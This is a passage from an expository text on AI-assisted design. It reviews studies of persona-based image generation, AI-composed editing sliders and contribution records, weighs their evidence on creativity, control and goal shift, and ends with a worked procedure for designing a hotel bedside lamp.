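A single recommendation is easy to accept and gives the designer nothing to compare it with. *Focus Gen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with proposals from a simulated audience. Its software contains 1,000 personas, each with an invented life story. The designer enters a brief, selects personas by characteristics such as age and income, and writes interview questions for them. A language model answers as each persona, and the software generates and revises a picture to suit those answers. The designer typically sees 20 to 30 pictures at once and can read the preferences behind each.

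The researchers measured variety with CLIP distance, a score for how much two images differ in content and appearance. Across five design tasks, the average distance rose from 0.12 with a generic assistant to 0.19 with personas. The largest increase was for interiors, from 0.05 to 0.14. Twenty people who compared grids of the images also tended to find the persona grids more varied. The personas' instructions were longer and more varied than the generic assistant's, so the gain may have come partly from the extra text.

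Software that worked from real people's preferences produced even more variety. The average distance was 0.26 when people could name their own priorities and 0.20 when they answered set questions about things like colours and lighting. A designer looking for new directions might therefore ask a client or user what matters most before asking about particular features.

Sixteen creative professionals then tried the software. One participant, P6, was impressed by a coffee festival poster built around a caffeine molecule because it gave her a new direction she hadn't considered. Everyone used their usual AI tool first and Focus Gen second, so the study can't show that Focus Gen worked better. It also didn't test whether seeing many proposals kept people closer to their own aims.

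An AI's surprising proposals can be based on stereotypes. Two participants designing a mascot for a beauty fair saw robot characters only after they included personas of another gender. They liked the robots, but the robots may have reflected the model's assumptions about gender rather than the taste of any real audience. Choi and colleagues point out that the surprise that makes an idea feel like a discovery can also make a stereotype attractive.

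Some participants treated the personas as evidence about real people. P10 called the software a good way to understand how people think "without directly conducting user research", but the study did not test whether the personas' preferences matched those of the groups they represented. P1 became more confident when personas produced ideas similar to his own. All the personas ran on the same language model, so their agreement supported his ideas much less than the same response from several real customers would have.

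### At selection: adjustable controls

An AI can also propose settings for the designer to adjust, instead of a finished picture. Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026) built an image editor that does this, Atelier, described in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*. (It is not the Atelier canvas that Guo and colleagues tested.) If a user wants a photo to look more dramatic, the AI might choose contrast and colour, set starting values and present them as sliders, which the user can change or delete. Dividing the AI's interpretation into parts addresses the tendency to accept a polished result whole.

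Twelve people with intermediate or professional experience each edited one photo with the AI-composed controls and another with controls they set up themselves. Eleven preferred the AI version, and eight said it helped them explore ideas or be more creative. Participants changed settings about 26 times a minute with the AI version, compared with 11 in the manual version, and on average accepted only about a third of the AI's proposals unchanged.

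Yet people felt significantly less in control with the AI version. When they compared the two directly, six felt more in control with the manual version and three with the AI version. P9 "got a little hooked on what the AI was suggesting". P1 described being guided in a certain direction but also having more possibilities. Participants may have felt less in control because they correctly noticed that the AI was steering them.

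The study compared the AI's adjustable controls with manual controls, so it doesn't show whether they are better than finished edits. They probably make it easier to reject part of a proposal. But the AI still chooses which sliders appear, and a contrast slider doesn't help a user remember that she wanted the photo to show how crowded the room was. Interviews suggested that people wanted to know why the AI had chosen particular settings.

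### Afterwards: records of who contributed what

Records of AI suggestions could help a designer see where an idea came from, particularly once she has adapted it and begun to think of it as her own. *Who Shaped What?*, released in autumn 2026, tested such a record in an image editor called Roop. Twenty people at a software company edited one picture using only their own requests and another with AI suggestions. Fourteen rated their creative contribution lower with the suggestions, four rated it higher and two rated it the same. The pictures and goals also differed between the two tasks.

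Participants then marked which parts of the second picture they had shaped themselves, before Roop showed them a heat map of their activity. For edits that began with an AI suggestion, Roop gave each part of the picture a score:

c = T + V + M + R + A

Here T is the number of messages the person sent, V is the number of suggestions she previewed, and M is the number of times she asked for similar ones. R is 1 if she rejected a suggestion, and A is 1 if she applied one. Roop then ranked the regions and coloured them by rank, so a tiny difference in activity could look large. If a picture had only two scored regions, with scores of 6 and 5, one would appear at the hot end of the scale and the other at the cold end.

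The record helped some people remember what they had done. P2 had credited the AI with most of the buildings, but then recalled giving opinions about them and decided that the work was shared. P10 remembered making a request about a road but still credited the AI, because P10 had become frustrated and given in to its version. The amount of activity is a poor measure of who set the direction, since a designer can give in after a long exchange.

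P10 also chose yellow boots for the figure because the AI had generated a yellow dress. If P10 had requested the boots with Roop's brush, the map would have given them its maximum score for human involvement and would not have shown that the AI's dress had influenced the colour. A useful record would need a note from the designer saying what prompted each important decision. Writing these notes takes time, and the designer may not always know what prompted a decision.

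### Afterwards: returning to the brief

To tell whether a design still serves its original purpose, the designer has to compare it with what she wanted at the start, since records of the process don't show this. Peng and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of generation often move a design away from the original intention, because each new version may overwrite something in the last. Their program DesignTrace keeps earlier versions and the links between them, so a designer can return to one and try another direction.

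An earlier version of a design does not always show what the designer's goal was at the time. DesignerlyLoop and ToMigo both keep the AI working from the designer's latest statement of intent. If she replaces "easy to repair" with "seamless", later designs can match the new statement perfectly and still be far from what she first wanted. She needs a dated copy of the original statement that neither she nor the software overwrites.

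Comparing the design with the brief makes the designer decide whether she still wants each change. She can still depart from the brief, since some first plans, like Petra's, are worth abandoning. None of the experiments above tested whether making this comparison affects what designers choose.

### Felt control and goal shift

Some of these measures made people feel more in charge. Designers rated DesignerlyLoop as more controllable, people who wrote their own ideas first felt more autonomy, and imitating a writer's style increased her sense of ownership. The AI-composed sliders made people feel less in charge, even though most people preferred them.

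None of the studies shows that a particular way of working prevents goal shift. Showing this would require a comparison group and a record of what people wanted before and after using the AI, and no study had both. People's sense of control can't replace that record. It is also a risky basis for choosing a tool, because in the style-matching result people felt more ownership while taking more of their text from the AI.

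### A procedure for one product brief

Suppose a hotel commissions a bedside lamp. Guests must be able to read without waking anyone, staff must be able to replace its parts, and it must cost no more than $40 to make. Electrical safety is compulsory, and the hotel leaves the lamp's appearance to the designer. The table shows one way to use AI on this brief and marks which parts are supported by the studies and which are inference.

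| Step | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before using AI, write down the purpose, the criteria, their order of importance and who may change each one. Sketch two or three lamps. | People who wrote their own ideas first felt more autonomy in a writing task. | This helps the designer keep her goal. |
| 2. Reread the list, add anything missing and save a dated copy. | In *ToMigo*, 16% of the features people wanted did not clearly follow from their briefs. | A dated copy makes goal shift easier to notice. |
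| 3. Put a working copy on an editable canvas and mark any criterion that the AI adds. | Experts gave higher ratings to designs made with the editable canvases that Wang and colleagues tested. | Marking the additions limits their influence. |
| 4. Ask for several lamps from different points of view, then show the best to hotel staff and guests. | Personas produced more varied pictures for Choi and colleagues. | More variety leads to a better-considered choice. |
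| 5. Once the direction is clear, turn off unrequested suggestions and lock settled decisions. | Peng and colleagues report that people found AI partners that followed their plan warmer and more competent. | This reduces unwanted changes to the goal. |
| 6. Before changing a criterion, write down a reason that someone can check without the AI, and consult whoever has authority over it. | None of these studies tested this step. | The whole step. |
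| 7. Compare the finished lamp with the dated list and sketches, and explain each difference. | The editing history in *Who Shaped What?* reminded some people of forgotten contributions. | The comparison reveals changes that the designer would reject. |

In step 3, the AI might add a socket for charging phones. The designer marks the socket as the AI's idea and asks the hotel about it, because it affects the purpose and the cost. If guests keep unplugging the existing lamps to charge their phones, that is a good reason to include the socket, regardless of how persuasively the AI described it.

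Later, she asks for a slimmer lamp, and the AI proposes a sealed body that would save $6. She likes the look, but staff could no longer replace the parts. Following step 6, she takes the proposal to the hotel and states both the saving and the loss of repairs. The hotel may accept it, perhaps because its staff have never had time for repairs, but she can't make that decision for the hotel by showing it an attractive picture without mentioning that the parts can't be replaced.

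The designer chooses the lampshade. Her first sketch had a plain one, but after an afternoon with the AI she drew a pleated one. In step 7, she asks herself whether she would take the plain lamp if it came ready-made. If so, she can go back to her first sketch. If she still prefers the pleats, she can ask herself again after a few days without the tool, before the hotel orders 200 lamps.
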